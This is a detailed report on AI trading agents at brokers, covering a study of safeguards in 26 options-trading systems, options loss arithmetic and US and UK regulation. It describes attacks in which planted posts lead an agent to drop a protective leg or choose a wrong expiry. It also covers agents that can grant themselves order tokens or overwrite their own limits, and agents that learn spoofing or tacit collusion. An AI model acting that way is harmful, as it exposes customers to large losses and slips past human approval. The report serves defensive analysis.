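The agent can also give her bad advice that she follows. Suppose it can see only one account, worth $50,000, of which $40,000 is in technology shares. It warns her that 80% of her money is in one industry and recommends selling half. But she also has $150,000 in bonds at another firm, so the true figure is 20%. If she follows the advice, she may pay tax on a sale she didn't need. The advice may seem convincing because it uses her real holdings, but she has a chance to remember the bonds before she sells.

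A read-only connection may encourage some customers to take a larger risk. A customer who wants her agent to trade may instead give her password to an agent that works through a browser. That agent could then access every account she can.

She could also lose protection against fraud. In an earlier dispute over retirement accounts, Schwab told clients that giving login access to outside data companies might void its Security Guarantee, according to The Daily Upside's *Schwab Requires Customers to Update Login Credentials Shared with Third-Party Platforms*. Schwab's new pilot offers a safer way to let an agent trade, so customers have less reason to share a password.

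### Customer choice and competition

Blocking agents also protects the firms' profits. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could move customers' idle cash to wherever it earns the most. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, or $10 a year on $10,000, while some online accounts pay 3.3% to 5%, or $330 to $500. National Law Review cites an estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year.

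JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves their money to earn more interest. Outside agents could offer the same service if JPMorgan let them move money. Schwab has a similar reason to restrict them, because it earns much of its revenue by investing customers' idle cash, as The Daily Upside's *Schwab Shows No Wear from AI Agent Disruption in Robust Third quarter* explains.

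But profit does not fully explain Schwab's choices. An agent that can place trades could move idle cash into a fund that holds short-term government debt, and Schwab would lose the use of that cash even though it never left the firm. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, thinks the threat is "completely overdone", since customers can already move their money online quickly. If he is right, most customers lose little when agents are blocked, but blocking them doesn't do much to protect the banks' deposits either.

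Competitors made the same complaint before AI agents arrived. When Fidelity acted against shared passwords for retirement accounts, the chief executive of Pontera, whose business depends on giving advisers access to those accounts through its software, called it an "anticompetitive power grab". JPMorgan's 2025 dispute with Plaid ended with Plaid agreeing to pay for data, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*. JPMorgan had found that only 13% of the data requests it received came from customers making transactions.

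US rules do not yet settle how much access outside companies should get. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required banks to share account data with companies that customers had authorised, and barred banks from charging for it. A federal court stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule, and the bureau is now reconsidering it. The rule dealt with access to data, so restoring it would not clearly require a broker to accept an agent's orders.

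Theo Wasserberg, an executive at the financial technology company Embat, argues for a compromise. Businesses already let employees use company bank accounts under mandates that set limits, require a second approver and record who authorised each payment. He told ABC Money that agents should have a digital version of such a mandate instead of open-ended credentials. A brokerage customer's mandate might let an agent read one account and spend up to $500 a day on three named funds, but make no transfers. Schwab's pilot already gives agents a connection separate from the customer's password, but Schwab mentioned no spending limit in its announcement.

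## A measurement of the safeguards in 26 options-trading systems

Each of the firms described so far chose its own controls. Wang and Saxena's options study, published in October 2026, compared the controls in 26 systems that let or help a language model trade options. Of these, 22 can place orders, 17 can act without a person approving each order, and 13 can incur unlimited losses. Only 3 require a person's approval in every configuration. These gaps matter more for options than for shares, because a small change to an options order can multiply the possible loss.

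### How options lose money

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, and a call gives the right to buy them. The fixed price is called the strike, and the right ends on an expiry date. The buyer pays the seller a premium, which brokers quote per share, so a contract with a quoted premium of $2.50 costs $250.

The buyer can let the option lapse, so she can lose only the premium. The seller keeps the premium but must trade if the buyer chooses to, which traders call assignment. If he sold a put with a $100 strike and the shares fall to $60, the buyer can make him pay $100 for each one.

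A seller can limit the loss by buying another option. In Wang and Saxena's example, described earlier, an agent sells a put with a $100 strike, buys one with a $95 strike and the same expiry, and keeps $1 a share, or $100 in total. Each option in such an order is called a leg, and the $95 put is the protective leg.

| Share price at expiry | Result with the $95 put | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
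| $105 | $100 gain | $100 gain |
| $98 | $100 loss | $100 loss |
| $95 | $400 loss | $400 loss |
| $80 | $400 loss | $1,900 loss |
| $50 | $400 loss | $4,900 loss |
| $0 | $400 loss | $9,900 loss |

The last column assumes that the agent paid for the $95 put and then lost its protection without getting any money back. An agent that never bought the $95 put would keep that money. If the $100 put sold for $2.50 and the $95 put cost $1.50, that agent would collect $250 and could lose $9,750.

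The loss from selling a put is limited because a share price cannot fall below zero. The loss from selling a call has no limit unless the seller holds the shares or another call to cover it. Someone who receives $1 a share for an uncovered call on 100 shares with a $100 strike loses $4,900 if the shares reach $150, and $19,900 if they reach $300. Human managers have made this mistake too. In 2018, a fund that had sold uncovered options on gas lost all the money of about 290 clients when the gas price jumped 18%, and it warned them that they might owe more.

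An agent trading shares can face an unlimited loss only if it sells short, and risk checks already look for short sales. With options, it can remove the cap on its loss by leaving out one leg of the trade, without changing its view of the market. The agent in the example expects the share price to hold up whether or not it buys the $95 put.

### How Wang and Saxena chose and scored the systems

Six searches on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, found 765 projects, and a keyword filter cut these to 468. The researchers read those and kept 215 in which a language model makes, proposes or vets options-trading decisions, or that give a model the tools to do so. Of the projects they rejected, 114 were not trading systems and 52 were options bots whose trading decisions did not involve a language model.

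Programmers created 198 of the 215 projects in 2026, and 129 appeared in the two weeks around one online contest held with Alpaca, a US broker that specialises in automated trading. The contest required every entry to trade options. Three-quarters of the projects had no stars, which are bookmarks from other GitHub users and a rough sign of interest. The number of projects is therefore a poor measure of how many people let an agent trade options.

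Wang and Saxena then scored 26 systems in detail. They included all 8 broker or exchange interfaces and both academic systems they had found, plus the 7 open-source projects with 20 or more stars. They picked the other 9 by hand from less popular projects to cover a range of designs. Those 9 are not a representative sample, so the results don't show that half of all options agents can lose without limit. Of the 17 systems chosen by rule, 11 can lose without limit.

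Each system received a mark for each of 18 safeguards. Seven guard against honest errors, for example by calculating the largest possible loss before a trade. Eleven guard against attackers, for example by authenticating news sources or providing a kill switch. A system earned full marks for a safeguard only if its code or documentation showed that something outside the model enforces it. It earned partial marks if the safeguard was optional or depended on an instruction in the prompt, or if the agent could clear it. The popular open-source project lumibot earned partial marks for 17 safeguards and full marks for none.

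Wang and Saxena read code and documents but did not attack any running system. A safeguard that a broker keeps private therefore received no credit, while a documented one counted even if somebody had switched it off. One person scored the first 13 systems, and a language model helped score the other 13. No second person scored them independently, so the scores close to the line between full and partial are the least certain. It is easier to establish from the code whether a tool can send an order without approval.

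### What the systems allow

Of the 17 systems that can act without mandatory approval, 10 have no gate. The other 7 have one that the agent can pass by itself, that is off by default, or that the user can remove. In tastytrade's system, for example, the agent can grant itself the order token. The unofficial Schwab server normally sends approval requests over Discord, but its documentation lists a setting called "jesus-take-the-wheel" that turns them off.

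In two more systems, the model can only veto trades that ordinary code has proposed. The eight broker and exchange interfaces scored as follows.

| Interface | Must a person approve every order? | Worst loss | Full marks for a pre-trade limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OKX | No | No ceiling | No |
| Public | No | No ceiling | No |
| Webull, local server | No | No ceiling | No |
| tastytrade | No | No ceiling | Yes |
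| Interactive Brokers | Yes | No ceiling | Yes |
| TradeStation | Yes | No ceiling | Yes |
| Alpaca | No | Limited by the cash or shares behind the option | No |
| Robinhood | No | Limited by the cash or shares behind the option | No |

The crypto exchange OKX, the US broker Public and Webull's local server have the weakest combination of safeguards, since one tool call can sell an uncovered option with no approval and no effective limit. Webull's code contains caps on the value and quantity of an order, but Wang and Saxena found that neither of the functions that check option orders uses them. The default cap of $10,000 would therefore stop an oversized purchase of shares but not the sale of an uncovered call.

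"No ceiling" describes the most permissive account, because Wang and Saxena assumed that the customer had the broker's highest level of approval for options trading. US brokers must approve each customer for particular kinds of options trade, and a customer without approval to sell uncovered options should not be able to sell them through an agent either. However, the broker bases that approval on the customer's experience and finances, not on the software that will place the orders. Brokers also do not always approve customers carefully. In 2021 FINRA found that Robinhood had used automated "option account approval bots" with limited human oversight.

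Ten of the 22 systems that can place orders earned full marks for pre-trade limits, but the scoring rules accept mandatory approval by a person as well as limits enforced by code. Three of the ten are the systems that always require approval, and no cap in code appears in the evidence published for them. If their marks rest on approval alone, only seven systems have a limit enforced by code, and tastytrade is the only broker among them.

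None of the 26 systems earned full marks for authenticating its text sources or for cross-checking its market data. A broker's role partly explains the missing text check, because a broker cannot authenticate an article that the agent found on another website. But brokers supply prices to agents and could compare those prices with an independent feed before accepting an order.

The two best-protected systems are small projects with almost no users (zero and three stars). Each enforces eight safeguards outside the model, while no broker enforces more than three. In one of the two projects, alpaca-options-agent, ordinary code proposes a trade and checks its risk, and the model can then only decline it. The code sends both legs in a single order, so the trade cannot go through without its protective leg. The system has run only on simulated money.

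Jake Nesler, the engineer who pushed his cautious agent towards riskier trades, published his system as OpenProphet, which is one of the 26. Wang and Saxena found that all of its limits are in settings that the agent can overwrite with one call. OpenProphet lacks protection against uncovered options, but it trades through Alpaca, a broker that rejects them whatever the agent's settings.

### Why a size cap and a person can both pass the order

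Selling the $100 put without its protective leg is a small order by most measures, since it involves one contract and brings in $250. A $10,000 cap on order value would let it through if the cap counted the premium, and so would a cap on the number of contracts.

A cap based on buying power has the same weakness, because it measures the security the broker requires and not the possible loss. Suppose a broker asks for $2,000 of security for each uncovered put. A $50,000 cap, which is tastytrade's default, would then allow 25 of them in one order. If the shares fell from $100 to $80, each put would lose $1,750 after the premium, and the order would lose:

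25 × $1,750 = $43,750

It would lose $243,750 if the share price fell to zero. A cap on the number of contracts cannot limit the loss on an uncovered call, even if the cap is one contract.

A customer who approves orders may also find the dangerous version more attractive. She sees a request to sell one put and receive $250, whereas she would have received $100 with the protective leg.

Past results can make it look even better. Suppose the agent repeats the trade every month on the same terms. The shares finish above $100 for 19 months, then fall to $50 in the twentieth.

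| | With the $95 put | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain after 19 months | $1,900 | $4,750 |
| Loss in month 20 | $400 | $4,750 |
| Total after 20 months | $1,500 | $0 |

After 19 months, an article could accurately report that the protection had cost $2,850 and never paid out. An agent that read the article might stop buying the $95 put, and a customer who checked the figures would find them correct.

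Wang and Saxena argue that human review limits how often an agent trades but not how much one order can lose. That is probably too pessimistic for a customer who knows options. If she asked for a two-leg trade and the approval request shows only one leg, she has a fair chance of noticing. But if she left the choice of strategy to the agent, she has nothing to compare the order with.

### Calculating the largest loss before the trade

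Wang and Saxena want the broker to calculate the most an order could lose, and to reject the order if that loss is unlimited or exceeds a cap on the account. The broker can do this without judging what the agent has read.

The calculation needs no forecast. If all the options expire on the same day, the value of the position at expiry changes in a straight line between one strike and the next. The largest loss must therefore occur at a share price of zero, at one of the strikes, or as the price rises without limit. For the protected trade, the code has to check three prices:

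- At $0, the agent pays $100 a share and sells at $95, for a loss of $400.
- At $95, it also loses $400.
- At $100, both puts expire worthless and it keeps $100.

Nothing changes above $100, so the largest loss is $400. The code also compares the number of calls the account has sold with the number it holds, counting each 100 shares as one call. If the account has sold more than it holds, each further $1 rise in the share price costs $100 per uncovered call, so the loss has no limit.

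The method needs an adjustment if the expiry dates differ. If the agent sells a two-month put and buys a one-month put to protect it, the sold put has no protection in the second month. The broker would have to treat it as uncovered from then on.

Wang and Saxena also want the broker to calculate the loss on each leg alone, because a safe order can become dangerous when only part of it fills. Suppose the broker sends the two puts to the market separately. The $100 put sells at once, but then the share price drops and the price of the $95 put rises above the agent's limit. The agent is left with an uncovered put it didn't intend to hold.

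Closing a trade can cause the same problem. If the $95 put is still worth 50 cents a share, the agent might sell it to recover $50. Although the agent is only selling something it owns, the account holder must still honour the $100 put, and the largest possible loss rises from $400 to $9,850. A broker that exempts closing orders from its limits, as Coinbase does for its spending caps, would miss this.

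Applied literally, a check on each leg alone would reject every trade like the one in the example, since the sold put by itself can always lose thousands of dollars. A more practical check would cover every position that a partly filled order could leave. The broker could buy the $95 put first, so that the agent could lose no more than the put's $150 cost while waiting for the other leg, or accept the two legs only as a single order that fills together. Wang and Saxena list the gap between legs as an open problem for brokers that send the legs separately.

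Only 4 of the 22 systems that can place orders earned full marks for calculating and enforcing a maximum loss. For two of the four, Alpaca and Robinhood, the published evidence describes a ban on uncovered options, not a dollar limit on each order.

Such a ban protects customers less than it seems to, because both brokers allow cash-secured puts, where the seller sets aside enough cash to buy the shares. If an account holds $10,000 and the agent leaves out the $95 put, the remaining order is a cash-secured put that can still lose $9,750. Wang and Saxena treat the dropped-leg attack as impossible at these brokers, but note that a manipulated put can turn an account's cash into shares that are losing value. The ban prevents unlimited losses and should keep the customer from owing more than she has. A $500 cap on the largest possible loss would also have stopped this put.

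Brokers already do much of the necessary arithmetic. Public's *Preflight multi leg* describes a function that estimates the financial effect of a multi-leg order before the trade. But the description of Public's order tool, reproduced in Glama's *place_multileg_order*, only suggests that the agent "consider" running that function first. Interactive Brokers' *New Order Preview* lists the expected changes to the account's position and to the collateral it must hold, but not the largest possible loss. To turn a preview into a safeguard, the broker would have to run it on every order and refuse those that fail.

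A strict loss limit would get in the way of experienced customers who sell uncovered options on purpose. Wang and Saxena suggest giving each agent its own options approval level, separate from the customer's, which no tool call could raise. Excluding uncovered selling from that level by default would remove the possibility of unlimited losses in six of the eight broker interfaces without changing the agents' code.

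### Losses within the limit

Wang and Saxena describe six ways to attack an options agent without changing its view of the market, and a ban on uncovered selling blocks only the one that removes a protective leg. An attacker can also lead the agent to choose the wrong expiry date. Suppose a company will publish its results on the 20th, but a planted post gives the date as the 12th. The agent buys a call that expires on the 14th. The results are good and the shares rise, but the call has already expired and the agent has lost its whole premium. A loss cap would limit how much the agent could spend on the call but would not correct the date.

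An attacker can also profit by trading with the agent. Each combination of strike price and expiry date is a separate contract, and many trade rarely, so one agent's orders can stand out. If the agent follows fixed rules, someone who studies its past trades can work out what makes it buy, publish something that triggers a purchase, and sell to it at an inflated price.

Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes an agent that might be vulnerable to this. Dean Ahrens, the young investor who reported turning $3,000 into $8,000, has an agent that searches records of options trades for large, aggressive purchases, scores them, and joins the most promising to try to profit from the momentum. Ahrens said one such trade, in two contracts on the chip maker Micron, returned more than 500%.

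These records do not show who made each trade or why. An attacker with enough money could make a few conspicuous purchases in a thinly traded contract, then sell to the agents that followed. Nobody has reported this happening to Ahrens. Wang and Saxena recommend that agents avoid thinly traded contracts and vary the timing of their orders, but nobody has measured how much this would help or what it would cost.

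### Changes at the brokers

None of the brokers named in the study appears to have replied publicly, but several offer products that its scores do not fully describe. For example, Wang and Saxena scored Webull's local server but not its hosted one, where the customer confirms each order. Webull added these order instructions to the hosted server on 16 September, according to its *Change Logs* (2026). The study's finding that Webull requires no approval therefore does not apply to the hosted server.

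The local server has been more exposed since 26 October, when Webull added news and community posts to both servers. An agent on the local server can now read strangers' posts and sell options through the same connection. Up to 7 November, the change log lists no new limit on option orders. Webull's Hong Kong documentation for the local server recommends previewing an option order before placing it, but the server provides separate tools for the two steps.

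OKX stresses that its agents cannot read the customer's keys and that its server offers no order tools if a key lacks permission to trade. These protections help a customer who wants a read-only agent, but they do not limit her losses once she gives the key permission to trade. OKX promotes its server for strategies with defined risk, yet Wang and Saxena found that its options tool has no separate order type for covered sales.

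Robinhood's documents are inconsistent about what an agent may do. Its support article describes agents as buying options, while the description of its order tool also allows covered calls, cash-secured puts and, for customers with a higher approval level, limited-risk spreads. The tool's description also conflicts with Finder's report that agents cannot place multi-leg orders. Wang and Saxena scored the more permissive version. If Robinhood enforces the support article instead, an agent can lose no more than the premiums it pays.

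The study counts Interactive Brokers among the three systems that require human approval in every configuration, but the company has since added an Autonomous Trading mode that does not require approval of each order. With that mode included, two of the 26 systems would always require approval, and 18 could act without it. The mode bans borrowing and short selling, which probably stops an agent acting alone from selling an uncovered call. The larger risk remains in the standard mode, where a customer with the highest options approval level can still submit her agent's draft order to sell an uncovered call.

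## The June 2026 letter to the SEC and the question of who answers for an agent's trades

Brokers have largely decided for themselves what an agent may do in a customer's account and who pays for its mistakes. On 23 June 2026, four weeks after Robinhood opened to outside agents, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins asking how the law applies. They asked 13 questions and requested written answers by 31 July (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). The published copy of the letter has seven signatures, but *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) also lists an eighth member, Brittany Pettersen.

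The deadline passed, and *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public answer by 13 August, either from the agency or in Atkins's own statements. The SEC may have replied privately. Three of the signatories are the senior Democrats on their subcommittees, but members of the minority party cannot compel the agency to answer.

### The thirteen questions

The lawmakers ask whether the SEC discussed these products with brokers before launch, whether it formally approved any of them, and whether it has required limits on funding, positions or order size. They also ask whether a broker's duties shrink when the customer's own agent makes the decisions. Those duties include supervision, record-keeping, seeking good prices for customers' orders and, under Regulation Best Interest, acting in a retail customer's best interest when recommending a trade.

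A second group of questions concerns the AI developer. The lawmakers want to know when a developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser, disclose conflicts of interest, or protect the portfolio data its model reads. They point out that AI companies have so far worked largely outside securities regulation. If a developer took money from a fund company to make its model favour certain funds, a customer would be unlikely to notice.

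The questions on market integrity are whether agents trained on similar data could trade in the same direction, and whether the SEC has assessed the risk that agents act on rumours, planted instructions or invented facts. The last question is whether the SEC has enough power to deal with these issues or needs new legislation.

The lawmakers also urge the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' predictive software. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025 and said any future regulation would require a new proposal, according to Cahill Gordon's *AI Compliance Considerations* (2025). The 2023 proposal would have been poorly suited to many trading agents because it covered software that firms use on their customers, and customers often bring these agents to the firm themselves.

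### What the customer agrees to

Four companies' terms put the investment risk on the customer, as Finder's *What happens to your money* found by reading their disclosures.

| Product | What the terms provide |
|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agents | The customer assumes all risk for the agent's trades. Robinhood does not control, supervise or audit the agent. |
| Public, Agents | The customer alone decides whether a strategy suits her, and must verify the instructions before activating it. |
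| SoFi, Composer | The customer makes the final decision on every trade. Composer does not monitor her investments unless it agrees to in writing. |
| Coinbase for Agents | The agent's output may be wrong and is not investment advice. The customer is fully responsible for her trading. |

At Public and SoFi, the customer makes her main decision before the first trade, when she approves an agent or sets its rules. This works if the rules have only one meaning. If she approves "buy more if the price falls 5%" without noticing that the agent will measure the fall from the peak, she gets trades she didn't want. SoFi lets her test the rules on past prices first, which could reveal the misunderstanding.

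Under Section 29 of the Securities Exchange Act, these terms cannot waive a broker's duties under that act. A term about the agent's decisions may also not cover the broker's own errors. If an agent sends one order for 10 shares and a fault in the broker's server turns it into two, the customer has a much better claim than if the agent had ordered 20. To make that claim, she would need a record of what the agent sent, which is a practical reason for the transaction logs that the lawmakers ask about.

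A claim against the developer is even less certain. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell, writing on LexBlog, expect developers, platforms and users to blame one another. They compare this to the dispute over whether people who write cryptocurrency software are liable for what others do with it, which courts have not definitively settled after years of argument.

### Why SIPC does not pay for a bad trade

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC), a nonprofit, protects customers of US brokerages when a broker fails and customers' assets are missing. It covers up to $500,000 per customer, including no more than $250,000 in cash. It doesn't cover a fall in the value of an investment or claims about bad advice.

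If an agent misreads a report and buys 100 shares at $20, and the price falls to $8, the customer has lost $1,200. SIPC has nothing to replace, because all 100 shares are still in her account. If the broker then went bankrupt and the shares could not be found, SIPC would help restore 100 shares worth $800, but not the $2,000 she paid for them.

People who rely on AI for investment decisions often don't know how little protection they have. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reports that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest. Yet only 40% of consumers know they have no recourse after acting on advice from a general-purpose AI tool, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

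### Whether an agent's choice counts as advice

If an agent's choice of trade counted as the broker's recommendation, Regulation Best Interest would apply to it. Brokers have good arguments that it does not count when the customer connects an outside agent. The customer picked the model and wrote the instructions, which the broker may never see. Similarly, a broker that executes an order based on a newsletter has not recommended the shares. To meet a best-interest duty, a broker would have to judge the output of a model it doesn't run, and many brokers would probably stop letting outside agents connect instead. Some customers would then give their passwords to browser agents, which have even fewer limits.

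The opposing arguments focus on what the agent does. US regulators have traditionally asked whether a message urges the customer to act and how closely it fits her circumstances. An agent that reads her holdings and picks a share for her tailors its output to her far more than a newsletter does. The broker also benefits from the resulting trades, and it built the tools that turn the model's text into orders. The Husch Blackwell lawyers think the law is especially hard to apply when a firm creates that path to the market instead of just offering software.

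An agent that trades without asking doesn't fit the idea of a recommendation very well, because the customer sees nothing until the trade is done. It is more like a human adviser with discretion over an account, who has a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests first. But it is unclear who the adviser would be. The lawyers list the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it and the firm that licenses it to users as possibilities.

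Responsibility for an agent's trades should probably depend on who supplies the agent and how much it decides. If a customer tells her own agent to buy 10 shares of Ford at a limit of $12, the agent is only passing on her order. If she tells Robinhood's in-app agent to invest $2,000 however it likes, the agent makes every choice, and Robinhood offers it under its own name and selected the models it runs on. Her broker should probably bear more responsibility in the second case.

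Atkins's position may support this distinction. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Chairman Atkins says firms using AI are responsible for missteps* quotes him as saying that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". Robinhood plainly deploys its in-app agent. The lawmakers asked roughly whether it also deploys a copy of Claude that a customer connects.

Treating the agent as an adviser would not guarantee that customers get their money back. Coinbase Advisor, a separate Coinbase product, is registered with the SEC as an investment adviser and owes its users a fiduciary duty, but Finder reports that users assume full responsibility for their trading. An adviser can do its job properly and still lose money. A retired customer who had asked for low risk would have a stronger case if the agent had sold uncovered calls in their account.

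### Market abuse without a human intention

Responsibility for breaking a market rule is harder to assign because the main US rules on manipulation depend on state of mind. The law on futures, for example, defines spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". LexBlog points out that nobody may have formed that intent if an agent places and cancels orders based on its own reasoning.

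A customer who tells her agent to place large orders and cancel them once the price moves has the intent herself. If she only asks for profit and the agent finds this method, the case against her is weaker. But a related futures rule also covers reckless conduct, so the case could be stronger if her broker warned her about the pattern and she left the agent running. In December 2024 staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, reminded firms that existing requirements apply to AI, but did not explain how the rules on intent apply to a system that trades by itself.

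The lawyers read Robinhood's "all risk" term as suggesting that the user would be responsible for any civil, regulatory or criminal violation by the agent. The term may help Robinhood in a dispute with the user, but prosecutors and regulators are not parties to the contract.

### What the regulators have said

US regulators have mostly said that their existing rules apply. FINRA, which oversees brokers, included a section on generative AI in its 2026 oversight report. Taft's *AI In The Crosshairs* (2026) quotes the section as saying that FINRA's rules "continue to apply when firms use GenAI or similar technologies". FINRA recommends testing models before use and monitoring their prompts and output afterwards. It also warned of agents that act without human approval or beyond the user's intended authority.

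FINRA found that firms mostly used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. The statement about firms' use clearly covers a broker that uses a model to summarise research, but it is less clear whether it covers a broker whose customer connects her own agent. IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reports that FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, repeated the general position on 15 October, saying that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI". That does not settle what the obligations are when the AI belongs to the customer.

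The SEC's examiners will look at a narrower problem. They announced on 23 October that they would check whether firms' controls match what they tell investors about AI, and whether algorithms give advice that suits each investor's profile, according to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026). If a broker vaguely promises that customers can set limits for their agents, an examiner could ask whether code enforces those limits or whether they are only instructions in a prompt.

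The CFTC may go further and write new rules. Its chairman, Michael Selig, said on 12 May that the agency might regulate the use of AI by exchanges and other regulated firms (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). He has also indicated that software for trading or financial advice will need guardrails, according to *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. Any such rules would affect agents' futures trades but not their ordinary share purchases, which the SEC oversees.

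The FCA has published the most detailed guidance on agents. On 24 November it told firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible for complying with the rules even when another company supplies the AI system. A developer cannot avoid the need for authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. The need for authorisation depends on what the developer's agents do, and giving financial advice or arranging credit may require it. The FCA admits that this is hard to judge when a model draws on a user's personal context, and the US definition of a recommendation raises the same difficulty.

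For customers who bring their own agents, the FCA expects firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what it may do and how the customer can get help. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payment instructions from an agent, and what liability they would take on. The FCA leaves these decisions to the firms, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* notes that it can fine firms, ban individuals and prosecute if they break existing requirements.

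Only some of these documents and statements are binding.

| Source | Status | Effect on trading agents |
|---|---|---|
| SEC market access rule | Binding | Applies to agents' share orders sent to an exchange, as it does to other orders |
| Regulation Best Interest | Binding | Applies if the agent's choice counts as the broker's recommendation |
| SEC proposal of 2023 | Withdrawn | None |
| SEC examination priorities for 2027 | Plan for inspections | Creates no new duty, but shows what examiners will check |
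| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Guidance | Existing rules apply when firms use AI |
| CFTC chairman's remarks | Statement of possible plans | None yet |
| UK Consumer Duty | Binding | Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers |
| FCA guidance of November 2026 | Guidance | Explains how existing UK rules apply to agents |

The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October that the regulator would make full use of its existing powers before asking for new ones, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). He said the boundary of regulation may eventually have to move, because tools that give general information instead of an individual recommendation fall outside it. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the further examples of good and poor practice the FCA published that month also create no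 new expectations.

### How agents could sell together

The herding that concerns the lawmakers can happen without agents communicating. Suppose 10,000 customers each hold $1,000 of stock in the same small company, and each customer's agent has a 10% chance of selling all of it on any given day. If the agents decide independently, about 1,000 of them sell each day, for a total of $1 million. The number hardly ever passes 1,100, so buyers can prepare for it.

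If all 10,000 agents instead run on one model and react to news identically, none sell on nine days out of ten, and all sell on the tenth. Sales still average $1 million a day, but the agents sell $10 million at once.

Most real cases would fall somewhere between the two. If *N* is the number of agents, *p* is each agent's chance of selling and *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, the standard deviation of the share of agents selling (a measure of how much it varies from day to day) is:

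√( *p*(1 − *p*) × [1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*ρ*] )

With no correlation, this comes to 0.3 percentage points in the example. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to 9.5 points, and perfect correlation raises it to 30. Adding more agents shrinks the 1/*N* term but barely changes the part that comes from correlation, so having many customers gives little protection if their agents make similar decisions.

The first sales can also cause more sales. A falling price sets off stop-losses and instructions to sell after a 5% drop, and brokers may sell the holdings of customers who borrowed.

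Wang and Saxena's simulated market, described earlier, gives some idea of the result. When the agents reacted to true bad news, they were right that the price would fall, but so many sold at once that they got less than the shares were worth.

Using models from different companies did not reliably prevent this. All three models usually sold on the unsourced headline about an SEC investigation, but OpenAI's and Google's models responded very differently to the Associated Press hoax. The correlation between models therefore depends on the story, so a measurement from one story is not a reliable guide to another.

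The simulation also made herding easier than it would be in most real markets. Every agent held the same stock and faced the same event, and the researchers decided how many other traders were ready to buy.

### How much retail agents trade today

Retail agents are still too few to move the market as a whole. Robinhood's latest figure of $1.6 billion covers at least four months of trading, which works out to less than $20 million per trading day. Americans trade hundreds of billions of dollars of shares a day, so even if all of the agents' volume had been in shares, it would be around a hundredth of 1% of the total or less.

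Customers' instructions differ too. After a 5% fall, one customer's agent may sell while another's buys, and the two orders could match each other. In Nof1's second contest, even models that received the same prompt traded at very different rates.

Both arguments are weaker for small companies. If 1% of Robinhood's roughly 200,000 agent customers each put $500 into one company, they would spend $1 million. That would be trivial for Apple, but it could overwhelm a stock with normal trading of $300,000 a day. Instructions may also become more alike if customers copy popular strategies from social media.

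The leverage that Barton and colleagues measured is some evidence of uniform behaviour. It was typically the same in calm and volatile markets, although mostly with simulated money. Agents with similar leverage are likely to be forced to sell at similar prices. This suggests that the conditions for herding exist, but nobody appears to have reported retail AI agents causing a real market to crash by selling together. People can also herd without AI, as they did after the fake Emulex press release.

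Professional firms trade much larger sums, but most of them seem to keep people in charge for now. In a survey the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents. Legal 500 reports that these agents mostly supported decisions that people made and carried out. The results describe only the firms that took part. In its examples of good practice, the FCA asks firms to know how much they depend on a single supplier or model. This would also help to show how many firms could make the same mistake at once.

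US exchanges already halt trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 drops 7% before mid-afternoon. The halt gives people time to check a false headline, but an agent may still sell when trading resumes. Burges Salmon, a British law firm, quotes remarks about stopping trading "market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown", and about whether existing rules are still sufficient for autonomous agents.

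### Agents that learn not to compete

Agents could also harm other traders by competing less. Economists call this tacit collusion when it happens without any agreement or message. Suppose two agents make the market in a rarely traded option, and each charges customers 5 cents a share more than the option is worth. There are 100 customers a day, each buying one contract on 100 shares, and the agents split them equally. Each agent earns:

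50 × 100 × $0.05 = $250 a day

If one agent cuts its charge to 4 cents, it wins all 100 customers and earns $400 that day. The other then matches the cut, and each earns $200 a day from then on. Over ten days, the first agent makes $400 + 9 × $200 = $2,200, compared with $2,500 if it had left its charge alone. An agent that expects this response therefore has a reason to keep the higher charge, and customers go on paying it.

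This is mainly a concern for agents that set prices. A retail agent that buys $200 of Ford has no power over the market price. But trading software can find a harmful strategy without anyone suggesting it, as the program in *The Agentic Regulator* did when it learned to spoof by trial and error. A regulator would have trouble proving an agreement between two agents that never communicated.

To find either collusion or herding, regulators would have to know which orders came from agents. Some brokers label them for their own customers, but an exchange or regulator would need labels that mean the same thing at every firm. The FCA asked its executive director Sheldon Mills to lead a review of how AI could change retail finance. His July 2026 report discussed a verifiable identity for each agent, which would show who is acting, for whom and with what authority. Addleshaw Goddard, another law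 firm, notes that the UK does not yet define agent identity, and that companies have begun setting their own standards, which may be incompatible.
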